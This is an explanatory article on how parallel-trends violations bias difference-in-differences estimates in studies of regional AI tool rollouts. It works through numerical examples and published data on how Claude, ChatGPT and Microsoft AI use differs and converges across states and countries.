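# Parallel trends violations in regional difference-in-differences studies of AI rollouts

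## How a before-and-after comparison of regions works

When a company releases an AI tool in some regions (countries, states or counties) before others, researchers can use the regions still waiting to estimate what the tool changed. The usual method is difference-in-differences (DiD), which takes the change in the average outcome where the tool arrived and subtracts the change over the same period where it did not. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to the physician Ignaz Semmelweis in the 1840s and describes it as now the most common design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences.

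AI products suit this comparison because companies often release them region by region. Change.org released an AI writing tool for petitions in other countries before Australia, New Zealand and India, according to *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025). Google launched AI Overviews in the United States three months before expanding them abroad, according to *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026).

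### Four averages and one assumption

Suppose an online marketplace releases an AI tool that writes product listings. Sellers in North get it at the start of summer. Sellers in South have to wait a year. With made-up numbers, the average seller posts this many listings per quarter:

| | Spring (before) | Summer (after) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (has the tool) | 50 | 62 | +12 |
| South (waits) | 40 | 47 | +7 |
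| Gap | 10 | 15 | +5 |

DiD estimates the tool's effect as 5 extra listings, which is North's increase of 12 minus South's increase of 7. South's sellers posted 7 more listings without the tool, so something else was raising listings that summer, and North's increase alone would include that effect. Comparing the two regions only in summer gives a difference of 15, but 10 of those listings were already there in spring. Subtracting South's increase from North's removes both problems.

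The tool's effect is 5 listings only if North would have grown by 7 without it, as South did, and reached 57. If North would have reached 60 anyway, the tool added 2 listings and the other 3 came from North's faster growth. The table doesn't show which of these is true.

Statisticians make this precise with potential outcomes. Each region has two possible outcomes in each period, one with the tool and one without it, and only one of them happens. The effect on the treated is the average difference between the two across the treated regions after the rollout. It is the tool's effect in North, which may differ from the effect it would have in South. Parallel trends is the assumption that without the rollout both groups' average outcomes would have changed by the same amount.

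Write T for the average outcome in the treated regions and C for the average in the comparison regions. Period 1 comes before the rollout and period 2 after it. A (1) marks the outcome with the tool and a (0) the outcome without it. Then

DiD = [T₂(1) − T₁(0)] − [C₂(0) − C₁(0)]

Now subtract and add T₂(0), the outcome the treated regions would have had in period 2 without the tool, and regroup:

DiD = [T₂(1) − T₂(0)] + { [T₂(0) − T₁(0)] − [C₂(0) − C₁(0)] }

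The square bracket at the front is the effect on the treated. The curly brackets hold the differential trend, δ: the change in the gap between the two groups that would occur with no rollout. So, leaving sampling noise aside,

DiD estimate = effect on the treated + δ

*An Honest Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) starts from this identity, and most of the difficulties with regional studies stem from it. Parallel trends means δ = 0. If δ is 3, an estimate of 5 means a true effect of 2, but if δ is 8, it means the tool reduced listings in North by 3 per seller. If δ is negative, a useful tool may appear to do nothing.

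The derivation makes two further assumptions. The first is no anticipation, meaning that the coming rollout doesn't affect the treated regions' spring outcome, so that outcome can be written as T₁(0). If North's sellers hold back listings in spring because they know the tool is coming, the spring average is too low and the estimate too high. The second is that North's rollout has no effect on South, so South's summer outcome can be written as C₂(0). This assumption would fail if North's sellers used the tool to take South's customers.

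### Why no data can settle δ

T₂(0) describes a summer in which North did not get the tool. That summer never happened, so a larger sample or longer series would not reveal δ for the period after the rollout. This is why Baker and colleagues call parallel trends "fundamentally untestable".

Researchers can measure how the gap changed before the rollout. Suppose that in winter, one quarter before the spring figures, North's sellers averaged 44 listings and South's 37. Between winter and spring, North grew by 6 and South by 3, so the gap widened by 3 before anyone had the tool, which is called a pre-trend. If the gap would have kept widening at the same pace without the tool, δ would be 3 and the tool's effect would be 2.

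Trends before a rollout may not continue after it. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2023) repeats an example in which boys' and girls' average heights rise in parallel until about age 13 and then diverge. A before-and-after comparison around that age could wrongly attribute boys' extra growth to bar mitzvahs. A pre-trend can also stop by itself, as it would if it came from a one-off spring promotion in North. A pre-trend is therefore indirect evidence about δ, and its usefulness depends on whether its cause continued after the rollout.

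### Different levels are harmless, different trends are not

North began with 10 more listings than South, but this does not affect the estimate because a constant gap cancels out in the subtraction. If both of North's figures were 100 higher, the estimate would still be 5. A study of an AI rollout can therefore compare rich regions with poor ones without bias, as long as the gap between them would have stayed the same had there been no rollout.

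Baker and colleagues compare 978 US counties in states that expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, in 2014 with 1,222 counties in states that had not expanded it by 2019. Deaths per 100,000 adults rose from 419.2 to 428.5 in the expansion counties and from 474.0 to 483.1 in the others. The gap between the groups is about 55 deaths, far more than the policy could plausibly change in one year, but the increases are 9.3 and 9.1, and the DiD estimate is 0.1 after rounding. Weighting counties by population changes the estimate to −2.6. Neither estimate is more correct, because the first is for the average county and the second is for the average adult. Anyone comparing countries as unequal in size as India and New Zealand has to make the same choice between averages.

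A gap in starting levels is harmless only if the trends are parallel on the scale being used. South's growth of 7 listings on a base of 40 is 17.5%. If North had grown by the same percentage without the tool, it would have reached 58.75, and the effect would be 3.25 instead of 5. When two groups start at different levels, they generally cannot grow by both the same amount and the same percentage. Claiming parallel trends in log sales is therefore different from claiming them in sales.

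### Reading an event-study plot

Most DiD papers show their evidence in an event-study plot, which repeats the calculation for every period. The researcher chooses a reference period, usually the last one before the rollout, and subtracts its gap between treated and comparison regions from the gap in each period. In the example, the gaps are 7 in winter, 10 in spring and 15 in summer. With spring as the reference, the plot has points at −3, 0 and +5.

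The point for spring is zero by construction, so it isn't evidence of anything. Points to its left are leads (periods before the rollout), and points from the rollout onwards are lags. North was 7 ahead of South in winter, and the −3 means that this gap was 3 smaller than in spring. Leads that climb towards zero, as here, indicate that the regions were already moving apart before the rollout.

If the tool did nothing and the regions drifted apart at a steady rate, the points would lie on one straight line through the rollout date. If trends were parallel and the tool worked, the leads would be near zero and the lags would move away from it. Readers therefore look for a jump or a kink at the rollout, which a smooth drift cannot easily produce. In the example, the line steepens from 3 per quarter to 5, which suggests an effect of 2, though three points are very little evidence.

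Each point normally comes with a confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data. Suppose the winter point of −3 has an interval from −8 to +2. The interval includes zero, so the pre-trend is not statistically significant, but it also includes a pre-trend of 8 per quarter, which is larger than the whole estimated effect. Tests on leads often have low power, so a wide interval around zero is only weak evidence that the trends were parallel.

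Abadie, Angrist and colleagues (2025), in *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence*, use the example of the many US states that began to let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent between 1969 and 1985. The reforming states had higher divorce rates than the other states beforehand, but the two groups' rates moved together. A single DiD estimate for all the years after reform is −0.22 divorces per 1,000 people, with a standard error of 0.16, which suggests little effect. In the event study, which estimates the effect year by year, divorces rise by around 0.3 per 1,000 in the first seven years. The effect turns negative by the ninth year and ends up at roughly −0.4, perhaps because the reform released a backlog of couples who already wanted to part. The leads, which are the estimates for the years before reform, rarely exceed 0.1 in either direction. Estimates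 far from the reform date are less precise because fewer states have data that far out.

Not every plot follows these conventions. Roth (2024), in *Interpreting Event-Studies from Recent Difference-in-Differences Methods*, simulated 100 units, half of them treated from the same date, with no treatment effect. The treated units' outcome rose by 0.5 per period relative to the untreated units. The traditional plot showed a nearly straight line, as it should. The default plot from a popular R package showed fairly flat leads and then a kink at the treatment date, and the plot from a Stata package showed a sharp downward jump.

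The kink comes from how the R package calculates its points. Its leads compare each period with the one just before, while its lags compare each period with the last one before treatment. A steady drift of 0.5 per period therefore appears as a row of leads at 0.5, followed by lags of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and so on. A reader used to older plots would see an effect where there is none. Setting the package's base-period option to "universal" removes the kink when all treated units start treatment at the same time, so it is worth checking which setting a study used before interpreting a kink.

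### Who decides which regions go first

The likely size of δ depends a good deal on why some regions got the tool before others. Often the supplier sets the order. It is reassuring that the regions then have no say, but the supplier's reasons can also be related to regional trends. A company that releases the tool first in its fastest-growing market builds a pre-trend into any later study, and one that starts with the languages its model handles best may do the same unintentionally.

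Sometimes a government forces access on or off, for instance when a regulator orders a chatbot offline in one country. The government, rather than the users or the supplier, then chooses the date, but it may be reacting to something that is itself changing the outcome.

Comparisons are hardest when regions choose for themselves whether to adopt a policy. US law required every state to join the Medicaid expansion until the Supreme Court made it optional in 2012. Four of the 22 states that expanded in 2014 were in the South, compared with seven of the ten that never did. Baker and colleagues point out that self-selection doesn't necessarily invalidate the comparison, and that much depends on what the decision-makers knew and acted on. If states decide based on their long-run death rates, the groups differ in their levels, and that difference can cancel out. If states react to an unusually bad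 year, the difference probably won't cancel out. For example, if a state bought an AI system for its tax office after a year of exceptional delays, the delays would probably have shrunk the next year anyway, and DiD would attribute the recovery to the software.

The parallel trends assumption holds without further argument only when the timing of the rollout is random. In that case, as Baker and colleagues note, a researcher does not need DiD and can use more precise estimators.

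### Access, use and what "untreated" means

A regional rollout gives people access to a tool but does not make them use it, and the effect of access can differ several-fold from the effect of use. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, where access to an AI assistant cut the time agents took to identify a customer's issue by 3.9% to 10.9%, depending on their earlier performance. The estimated effects of using the assistant were larger, because not everyone with access used it.

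If only a quarter of North's sellers try the listing tool, and it changes nothing for the rest, then 5 extra listings per seller with access means 20 per seller who uses it. Dividing by a quarter also quadruples the error. If 3 of those 5 listings are due to δ, then 12 of the 20 have nothing to do with the tool. When uptake is low, a small differential trend therefore adds much more error to the estimated effect of use than to the estimated effect of access.

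An "untreated" comparison region in 2026 almost certainly has people using AI already, just not the product under study. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) has a sample of 686,722 conversations with AI from users in 227 countries, over just six months. The outcome "without the tool" is therefore the outcome with every rival chatbot still available, and DiD estimates what one more product adds to them. That effect can be close to zero even where AI as a whole has changed a great deal. Rival products also affect δ. If their use is growing faster in North than in South, and they help sellers write listings too, the gap between the regions will widen whether or not the marketplace releases anything.

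## How AI use is spreading across states and countries

People in some regions took up AI much faster than people in others, well before most of the rollouts that researchers now study. AI companies can see roughly where their users are, and a few publish figures by state and country. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes the most detailed series.

### An index of use per person

Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, introduced an index of how heavily each region uses Claude, working from a random sample of one million conversations. For a US state it is

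index = state's share of US Claude use ÷ state's share of the US working-age population

and for a country it is the same ratio with world totals. Working age means 15 to 64. A state with 2% of the country's working-age people and 4% of its Claude use has an index of 2. In August 2025 the District of Columbia had 3.82, Utah 3.78 and California 2.13, while the lowest quarter of states lay between 0.21 and 0.42. Countries differed even more, from 7 in Israel down to 0.27 in India and 0.2 in Nigeria.

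The index is relative, so one state can rise only if others fall. If everyone in the US doubled their use of Claude, no state's index would change. The index therefore shows which states are gaining on others, but not how fast use is growing in any of them.

### States are converging and countries are not

In its January report, Anthropic (2026) used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly Claude use is spread across states. The coefficient is 0 when use per person is the same everywhere and approaches 1 when a single state has all of it. It fell from 0.37 to 0.32 between August and November 2025, a large change for three months, and Anthropic estimated that the states would reach equal use per person in 2 to 5 years.

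By March the catch-up had slowed, and Anthropic lengthened the estimate to 5 to 9 years. After adjusting for population, so that every state counts as if it were the same size, the five states with the highest use per person accounted for 30% of use in August and 24% in February. If use per person were equal everywhere, five of the 51 areas would account for just under 10%, so most of the gap remained.

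Among countries, by contrast, AI use became more concentrated, if it changed at all. Anthropic found no change in concentration between August and November, but by February the top 20 countries' share of population-adjusted use had risen from 45% to 48%.

The school calendar could partly explain a rise that small. Each of these reports used a sample from a single week, and in the February week students in some countries were on holiday. Coursework's share of conversations fell by 12 percentage points in those countries and by 5 where school was in session. Coursework also makes up a larger share of Claude's use in poorer countries, so a drop in homework would probably reduce use most where it was already low. The February week also overlapped with Anthropic's Super Bowl adverts, which brought in many first-time users, presumably most of them American.

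February 2026 is still the latest point in the series. The main text of Anthropic's June report has no new convergence estimate. By then Anthropic had also switched to continuous sampling and begun pooling chats with sessions in Cowork, its agent product, so joining the new figures to the old ones risks mistaking a change in what Anthropic counts for a change in use. The daily data show how sharp a local shock can be. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

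States may be converging because technical users adopt AI first and people with everyday questions follow. Anthropic uses this adoption curve to explain why Claude's uses have become more varied, but its reports don't settle why states would converge. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations on Claude's consumer app between November and February. States with few programmers would start with low use and gain when everyone else joined. The obstacles to convergence across countries are harder to remove. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity supply, connectivity and skills among them.

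### How sampling noise speeds up convergence

Anthropic's estimates of the time to equal use come from a regression across states:

ln(index now) = α + β ln(index one quarter ago) + error

A state with average use has a logarithm of 0, since ln(1) = 0, and every other state's logarithm measures its distance from average. Anthropic's estimates of α are all close to zero, so β is the fraction of that distance remaining after one quarter. The distance halves in ln(0.5)/ln(β) quarters, which is one quarter when β is 0.5. If β is 1, the states never converge.

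| Estimate | β | Half the distance gone | 90% gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.77 | 8 months | 2.2 years |
| Two-stage least squares, weighted by population | 0.86 | 14 months | 3.8 years |
| Two-stage least squares, unweighted | 0.89 | 18 months | 4.9 years |
| Benchmark for 20th-century technologies | 0.99 | 17 years | 57 years |

The least-squares estimate of β is too low because the index contains sampling noise. Suppose two states both have a true index of 0.5 that doesn't change, but by chance one measures 0.45 in August and the other 0.55. The next sample's errors are independent of August's, so on average both states come out at 0.5, and the state that looked lower seems to have caught up. Across all states, this multiplies the true β by the share of the variation in the logarithm of the August index that is real. If 20% of that variation were noise, least squares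 would give a β of 0.8 even if no state were converging.

Noise of that size is plausible. A state with 100 sampled conversations has a random error of about 10% in its index, even if each conversation is an independent draw. For this reason, Appel and colleagues excluded states with fewer than 100 conversations from their ranking.

Anthropic uses two-stage least squares to address sampling noise. The first stage predicts each state's August index from the mix of jobs in its workforce, and the second uses only the predicted part in the regression. Job statistics come from a different source, so they shouldn't be correlated with the noise in Anthropic's sample. The resulting β is 0.86 or 0.89, compared with 0.77 from ordinary least squares. If noise explains the whole difference between 0.77 and 0.89, it made up about 13% of the variation in the August index.

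The corrected estimates are also less certain. Only the unweighted one differs from 1 at the 10% significance level, so the evidence for convergence is much weaker after the correction.

The forecast of equal use also depends on the assumption that every state is moving toward an index of 1. A state with many programmers might keep using Claude more than others indefinitely. A β of 0.89 would still describe what happened that autumn, when the part of the gap associated with workforce mix shrank by about 11%, but it would not imply that the gap ever closes.

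The slowdown between the two reports may also have been smaller than it looks, because the two ranges are built from different kinds of estimates. January's range of 2 to 5 years runs from the least-squares estimate to the corrected ones, while March's range of 5 to 9 years runs from a weighted estimate to an unweighted one. January's corrected estimates alone were 4 to 5 years, close to the low end of March's range.

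### What predicts use

Income is the main predictor of AI use across countries. Appel and colleagues found that a country with 1% higher GDP per working-age person has about 0.7% higher Claude use per person. Across US states the difference is 1.8%, but income explains less than half of the variation between them.

In Anthropic's November data, the share of a state's workers in computer and mathematical occupations accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variation in AI use between states. A state with twice another's share of these workers has roughly 28% higher use per person.

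Income and job mix are hard to separate as explanations for AI use across countries because rich countries have more office work. *The Jagged Global Economy* by Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) scores 141 countries on how much of their work AI could speed up, given the jobs people do. The score alone explains 77% of the variation in Claude use, 81% in countries' ranks for ChatGPT use and 61% in Microsoft's measure of AI use. Once the researchers include income and the white-collar share of employment, the score explains almost no additional variation.

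Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower use in countries whose languages have little digital text, even after adjusting for income and internet access. A rollout that starts with the languages a model handles best therefore probably starts where use is already higher.

### Microsoft's and OpenAI's figures

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) counts people instead of conversations. It measures the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. The products include ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as well as Microsoft's own, so the measure doesn't depend on one chatbot's popularity.

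Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* and *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* give average AI use for the Global North and South. 凤凰网's *微软报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary, gives the latest averages, which Microsoft released in September.

| Period | North | South | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
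| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the divide in AI use between North and South as widening, and in percentage points it is. The ratio has hardly changed, which fits Anthropic's finding that countries are neither converging nor diverging much. The choice of scale matters here too, because a researcher would find a clear pre-trend between North and South in percentage points but almost none in logarithms.

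South Korea and Japan, two rich neighbours, show the same pattern. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, AI use rose from 37.1% to 40.6% in South Korea and from 22.5% to 24.7% in Japan. The gap between them widened by 1.3 percentage points, but use grew by between 9% and 10% in both countries.

Microsoft's method probably hides some of the differences between countries. As Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, the estimates start from Windows users who agree to share diagnostic data, and Microsoft then scales them up to account for other devices and phones. Where few users agree, as in parts of Europe, Microsoft blends the country's figure with the world average. If a country's rate of agreement is half the global average, the two figures get equal weight. If use rose by 4 points in that country and by 1 point worldwide, the published rise would be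 2.5 points. Two such countries can therefore appear to have parallel trends partly because both estimates include the same world average.

Microsoft's county estimates for the US have a similar problem. Many county samples are small, so *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model that draws on information from neighbouring counties. Each estimate is steadier as a result, but estimates for neighbouring counties also become more similar, and researchers would often want to compare those counties.

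OpenAI publishes countries' ranks by ChatGPT use per person but not their rates, so its country data can't show whether the gaps between countries are closing. Every country could keep its rank even if those gaps doubled.

### What one supplier's records leave out

A user who switches from Claude to a rival disappears from Anthropic's data but still uses AI. The convergence across states could therefore be specific to Claude, whose early users were unusually technical.

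The ranking of states by AI use depends on the data source. In the August 2025 data, California's use of Claude per person was more than twice that of Texas. Microsoft's figures, as reported by Fortune (2026), put Texas slightly ahead, with 35.4% of working-age people using AI against 34.1% in California. Arizona was in the lower half of states for Claude use, but *Washington, D.C., Arizona, and Colorado Lead in Reported Business AI Use* (O'Bannon, 2026) places it near the top for reported business use in the first half of 2026. The dates and definitions differ, but a researcher who sorts states into "high-use" and "low-use" groups would get different groups from each source.

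Microsoft's US report also doesn't clearly confirm that low-use places are catching up. It describes AI as spreading fastest in places with younger people, strong digital infrastructure and knowledge-intensive work, according to Route Fifty's *Report shows steady, yet uneven, AI adoption across US* (2026). But the figures Route Fifty gives are levels of use, such as 73.2% in the college town of Williamsburg, Virginia, which don't show that use is still growing faster there than elsewhere.

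### Regions chosen for their level of use

Suppose a supplier launches a new product first in states that already use AI heavily. If one state has an index of 2, another has 0.5, and both follow Anthropic's slower estimate, a β of 0.89, their indexes would be about 1.5 and 0.65 a year later even without the launch. The first state's use per person would go from four times the second's to 2.4 times.

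If total use is growing quickly, the gap between the same two states can widen in absolute terms even as the ratio between them shrinks. For example, if average use doubles over that year from 10 conversations per person to 20, the high-use state goes from 20 to about 31 and the low-use state from 5 to about 13, so the gap widens from 15 conversations to 18.

Either way, the two states were on different paths before the launch, and DiD would attribute the difference to the new product. The same problem arises when a company launches first in rich countries, where the share of people using AI has been rising by more percentage points per quarter than in poor ones. How much this biases estimates for sales, wages or exam results depends on how strongly those outcomes respond to AI use.

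## Why regions diverge before a rollout begins

Catching up is only one reason why the gap between two regions can change without a launch. The common reasons differ in what they do to the gap before the launch, and in what they would do to it afterwards if the new tool had no effect:

| Cause | Gap before the launch | Gap afterwards, if the tool does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier picks regions that are growing faster for lasting reasons | Widens steadily | Widens at the same pace |
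| A region adopts after an unusually bad spell | Moves sharply just before | Moves back |
| Low-use regions catch up | Shrinks | Shrinks more slowly |
| Regions follow the same S-curve at different times | Widens, then shrinks | Depends on where on the curve the launch falls |
| A new AI model helps some regions more than others | Steps up or down at the model's release | Stays at its new level |
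| People react to the coming rollout | Moves once they hear of it or find a way in | Is measured from a distorted baseline |

### Lasting trends and temporary shocks

A lasting trend is the easiest case to correct. If the marketplace launches its tool in North because North's population is growing, the extra growth in listings will continue after the launch, so subtracting the pre-trend gives the right estimate of the tool's effect.

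Difference-in-differences fails when the launch follows a temporary shock. In 1978 the economist Orley Ashenfelter found that people who joined US job-training programmes had typically seen their earnings fall in the year before, a pattern economists call Ashenfelter's dip. In *Parallel Trends and Dynamic Choices*, Marx, Tamer and Tang (2022) quote his explanation that the Department of Labor had instructions to enrol unemployed workers. Some of them would have found work again without any training, so a before-and-after comparison with other workers wrongly attributes their recovery to the programme.

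In the extreme case, a programme takes everyone who is out of work and nobody else. The participants' employment rate starts at 0%, so it can only rise, while everyone else's starts at 100%, so it can only fall. Marx and colleagues prove that parallel trends then holds only if nobody's employment would have changed without the programme.

The same thing can happen to a state that buys an AI system for its tax office after a year of exceptional delays. Suppose the office normally clears 100 returns per clerk per week, like offices elsewhere, but cleared only 92 in the year before the purchase. What happens next depends on ρ, the share of the shortfall that would remain a year later without the software.

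| ρ | Pre-trend | δ | Error after subtracting the pre-trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the shortfall is permanent) | −8 | 0 | +8 |
| 0.5 (half remains) | −8 | +4 | +12 |
| 0 (full recovery) | −8 | +8 | +16 |

The pre-trend is the same in every row, so the researcher can't use it to tell which row applies. Extending it in a straight line makes the error larger in every row, because this predicts a further fall of 8 that doesn't happen.

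When ρ is 1, plain DiD is exactly right despite the large pre-trend. Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2026) warn in *When should pre-trends be parallel?* that researchers may discard sound studies because of such pre-trends.

A flat pre-trend can be just as misleading. Suppose a supplier picks the regions with the lowest average sales over the last two quarters. Sales in those regions were probably unusually low in both quarters, so their gap with other regions looks stable, then shrinks after the launch as sales return to normal. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects via Dynamic Panel Data Methods* (2024) proves that when selection treats the earlier periods alike and outcomes depend on their own past values, pre-trends can be exactly parallel even though parallel trends fails after the launch. A larger sample doesn't help, because there is no difference in pre-trends to detect.

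### Convergence with no treatment effect

Suppose a state with a use index of 0.5 gets a tool that has no effect, and a state with an index of 1.5 gets it later. Both states follow Anthropic's convergence model with β = 0.89, the slowest of its estimates for US states, so each state's logarithmic distance from average use shrinks by 11% a quarter.

| | Treated state | Waiting state | Log gap |
|---|---|---|---|
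| Four quarters before | 0.33 | 1.91 | 1.751 |
| Launch | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.099 |
| Four quarters after | 0.65 | 1.29 | 0.689 |

The log gap narrows by 0.652 in the year before the launch and by 0.409 in the year after. DiD therefore estimates an effect of 0.409 when the true effect is zero. Since e^0.409 is about 1.5, this estimate implies that the tool raised use by about half.

A careful researcher would notice the pre-trend and might assume the treated state would have kept catching up at the same pace. Subtracting that projected catch-up of 0.652 from 0.409 gives −0.243, so a useless tool now appears to have cut use by 22%.

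The straight line fails because the gap shrinks by 11% each quarter, so the amount it closes by falls from 0.193 in the first of these eight quarters to 0.085 in the last. Extrapolating from only the final quarter before the launch, when the gap closed by 0.136, would still produce a false loss of 0.134.

The correct adjustment multiplies the gap at launch by the share of it that disappears:

δ = (β⁴ − 1) × gap at launch = (0.627 − 1) × (−1.099) = 0.409

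The gap is negative here because the treated state starts behind. The formula works only if β is known and constant and both states are approaching the same level of use. A researcher who doubts any of these assumptions can at best bound the effect.

### Two regions on the same S-curve

New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of new users. The standard formula for this S-curve is the logistic function:

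share of people using it = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5t))

Here t counts quarters from the midpoint, when half the population uses the technology, and 0.5 is the growth rate per quarter.

Suppose two regions follow this curve, one four quarters behind the other. The leading region receives a new AI product two quarters after it passes the curve's midpoint, and the product again has no effect.

| | Leader | Follower | Gap in points | Ratio | Gap in log-odds |
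|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four quarters before | 26.9% | 4.7% | 22.15 | 5.7 | 2 |
| Launch | 73.1% | 26.9% | 46.21 | 2.7 | 2 |
| Four quarters after | 95.3% | 73.1% | 22.15 | 1.3 | 2 |

The gap widens by 24.1 percentage points before the launch and narrows by 24.1 points after it. DiD therefore shows a false loss of 24.1 points, and subtracting the pre-trend doubles the false loss to 48.1 points.

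In logarithms, which measure ratios, the gap shrinks by 0.735 each year. DiD again shows a loss, but subtracting the pre-trend now gives exactly zero, only because the launch happens to fall midway between the two regions' midpoints.

The log-odds of a share p are ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the ratio of users to non-users. On the logistic curve, they rise by 0.5 every quarter, so the log-odds of a region four quarters ahead are always 2 higher. Trends are parallel on this scale, and DiD correctly finds no effect.

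More frequent data would make the problem in percentage points easier to see. In the four quarters before launch, the gap is 24.1, 16.0, 8.1 and 2.2 points smaller than in the launch quarter, and in the four quarters after, it is smaller by the same amounts in reverse order. A quarterly event-study plot would show this as a smooth rise and fall, whereas a real effect would more likely appear as a break. In annual data, the same pattern appears as a sharp peak at launch.

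The trends are parallel in log-odds here only because both regions have the same growth rate and the same ceiling of 100%. Real regions may differ in both. Between the second half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the gap between Microsoft's averages for the Global North and South also widened in log-odds, from 0.69 to 0.74.

### When the choice of scale matters

*When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2020) shows that parallel trends holds under every transformation that keeps outcomes in the same order, such as taking logarithms, only if the two groups' whole distributions, as well as their averages, would change in the same way without treatment. This means that, for any threshold, the proportion of outcomes below it would have to change by the same amount in both groups.

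They show that distributions with this property have the form

F = θG + (1 − θ)H

F, the distribution of outcomes without treatment in one group at one date, is a mixture of G and H, with weight θ on G and 1 − θ on H. G can change over time but is the same for both groups, while H can differ between the groups but doesn't change over time. If θ is 1, the groups have the same distribution of untreated outcomes at every date, as they would after random assignment. If θ is 0, neither group's distribution would have changed over time without the treatment.

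Roth and Sant'Anna illustrate the mixture with a population split evenly between younger and older workers. Younger workers earn the same in both groups, and their pay rises over time. Older workers earn more in the treated group, but their pay stays constant. Average earnings start at 22.65 in the comparison group and 51.10 in the treated group. In both groups, average earnings rise by 10.47 and average log earnings rise by 0.50.

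Regions that get an AI product early usually differ from the others, and AI use is rising almost everywhere, so if trends are parallel on one scale, they will probably not be parallel on another.

If the outcome is whether each person uses AI, changing the scale achieves nothing, because replacing 0 and 1 with any other two numbers only rescales the difference. Researchers choose between percentage points, logarithms and log-odds when they first calculate each region's share of users and then transform it.

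Roth and Sant'Anna also propose a test. Parallel trends on every scale implies a particular distribution of outcomes for the treated group without treatment, and the test checks whether that distribution is possible. It is impossible in the S-curve example, because the follower's share rises by 46.2 points after the launch, and adding this to the leader's 73.1% implies that 119.3% of the leader's population would have used AI.

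The test gives different results for US states that raised their minimum wage, depending on the starting year. Starting from 2007, the method implies that a negative number of people in those states would have earned roughly $5 to $7 an hour in 2015 without the increases, so the test rejects the hypothesis that parallel trends holds on every scale (p < 0.001). Starting from 2010, it doesn't reject the hypothesis (p = 0.29), but this is weak evidence that the hypothesis is true, because the implied wage distribution can be possible and still be wrong.

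### New models that help some regions more

The impossible result for 2007 may come from a rise in the federal minimum wage, which Roth and Sant'Anna suggest removed more low-paid jobs in states without a minimum wage of their own. The law changed everywhere at once, but more workers in those states were exposed to it.

A new AI model can do the same. Suppose a model that is much better at programming raises programmers' pay by 5%. Programmers earn 6% of all wages in the treated state and 2% in the comparison state. Average pay then rises by 0.3% in the treated state and 0.1% in the comparison state, a difference of 0.2 percentage points without any regional rollout.

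How much this biases a study depends on when the new model takes effect. If its full effect arrives two quarters before the regional launch, it appears as a step in the leads and is already part of the baseline. If the supplier releases the model in the same week as the regional product, the effect doesn't appear in the leads, and DiD adds the 0.2 points to the product's estimated effect.

AI companies release new models every few months, and the small effects of several releases can look like one steady trend in quarterly data. The trend will continue only while new models keep helping the same occupations. A model that is unusually good at medical paperwork could benefit a different set of states.

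### Waitlists, announcements and VPNs

People may also change what they do because they know a tool is coming. This affects the baseline from which DiD measures the change. If *a* is the effect of the coming rollout on the treated regions' average just before the official start, then

DiD estimate = effect on the treated + δ − *a*

Suppose the listing tool really adds 5 listings per seller in North. If sellers on the waitlist hold back an average of 2 listings in spring, *a* is −2 and DiD gives 7. If instead a fifth of North's sellers already reach the tool through a VPN, which hides their location, and gain the same 5 listings each, *a* is +1 and DiD gives 4.

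Early VPN use makes North pull ahead of South before the official launch, just as faster underlying growth would. But faster growth makes the DiD estimate too high, while VPN use makes it too low, so a researcher who sees only the rising leads could adjust the estimate in the wrong direction.

One solution is to use an earlier reference period, before anyone in North had heard of the tool, but parallel trends then has to hold for longer. Researchers also need to know when people first reacted. An announcement date may not show this, because VPN use may start whenever the tool launches somewhere else. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (Fenaroli, 2026) derives bounds that allow for anticipation and differential trends at the same time.

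VPN access to the tool in South is a separate problem because it leaves South partly treated. If sellers there start using the tool only after North's launch, DiD understates the effect and the pre-launch coefficients look normal.

### Which adoption decisions fit parallel trends

Whether treated and untreated regions are likely to follow different trends depends on what the people choosing the regions know. Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022) prove in *Selection and parallel trends* that parallel trends holds for every way of choosing regions based on given information only if that information doesn't predict how outcomes would change without treatment. This requirement gets stricter as the decision-makers know more.

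| What the choice may depend on | What parallel trends then requires |
|---|---|
| Anything, including future shocks | Every region would have changed by the same amount |
| Shocks up to the launch | Those shocks are permanent on average (ρ = 1) |
| The gains and costs of adopting | Gains and costs don't predict the change without treatment |
| Fixed characteristics | Fixed characteristics don't predict the change without treatment |

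Data from the waiting regions alone are enough to reject the requirement in the top row, because outcomes in those regions almost never all change by the same amount. Parallel trends therefore involves an assumption about how regions came to be treated, even if a study never states it.

A particular choice can satisfy parallel trends without meeting these requirements, but only by coincidence. In one of Ghanem and colleagues' simulations, the errors cancel when the decision-makers' patience and the persistence of shocks happen to have the right values, which a researcher would have no reason to expect.

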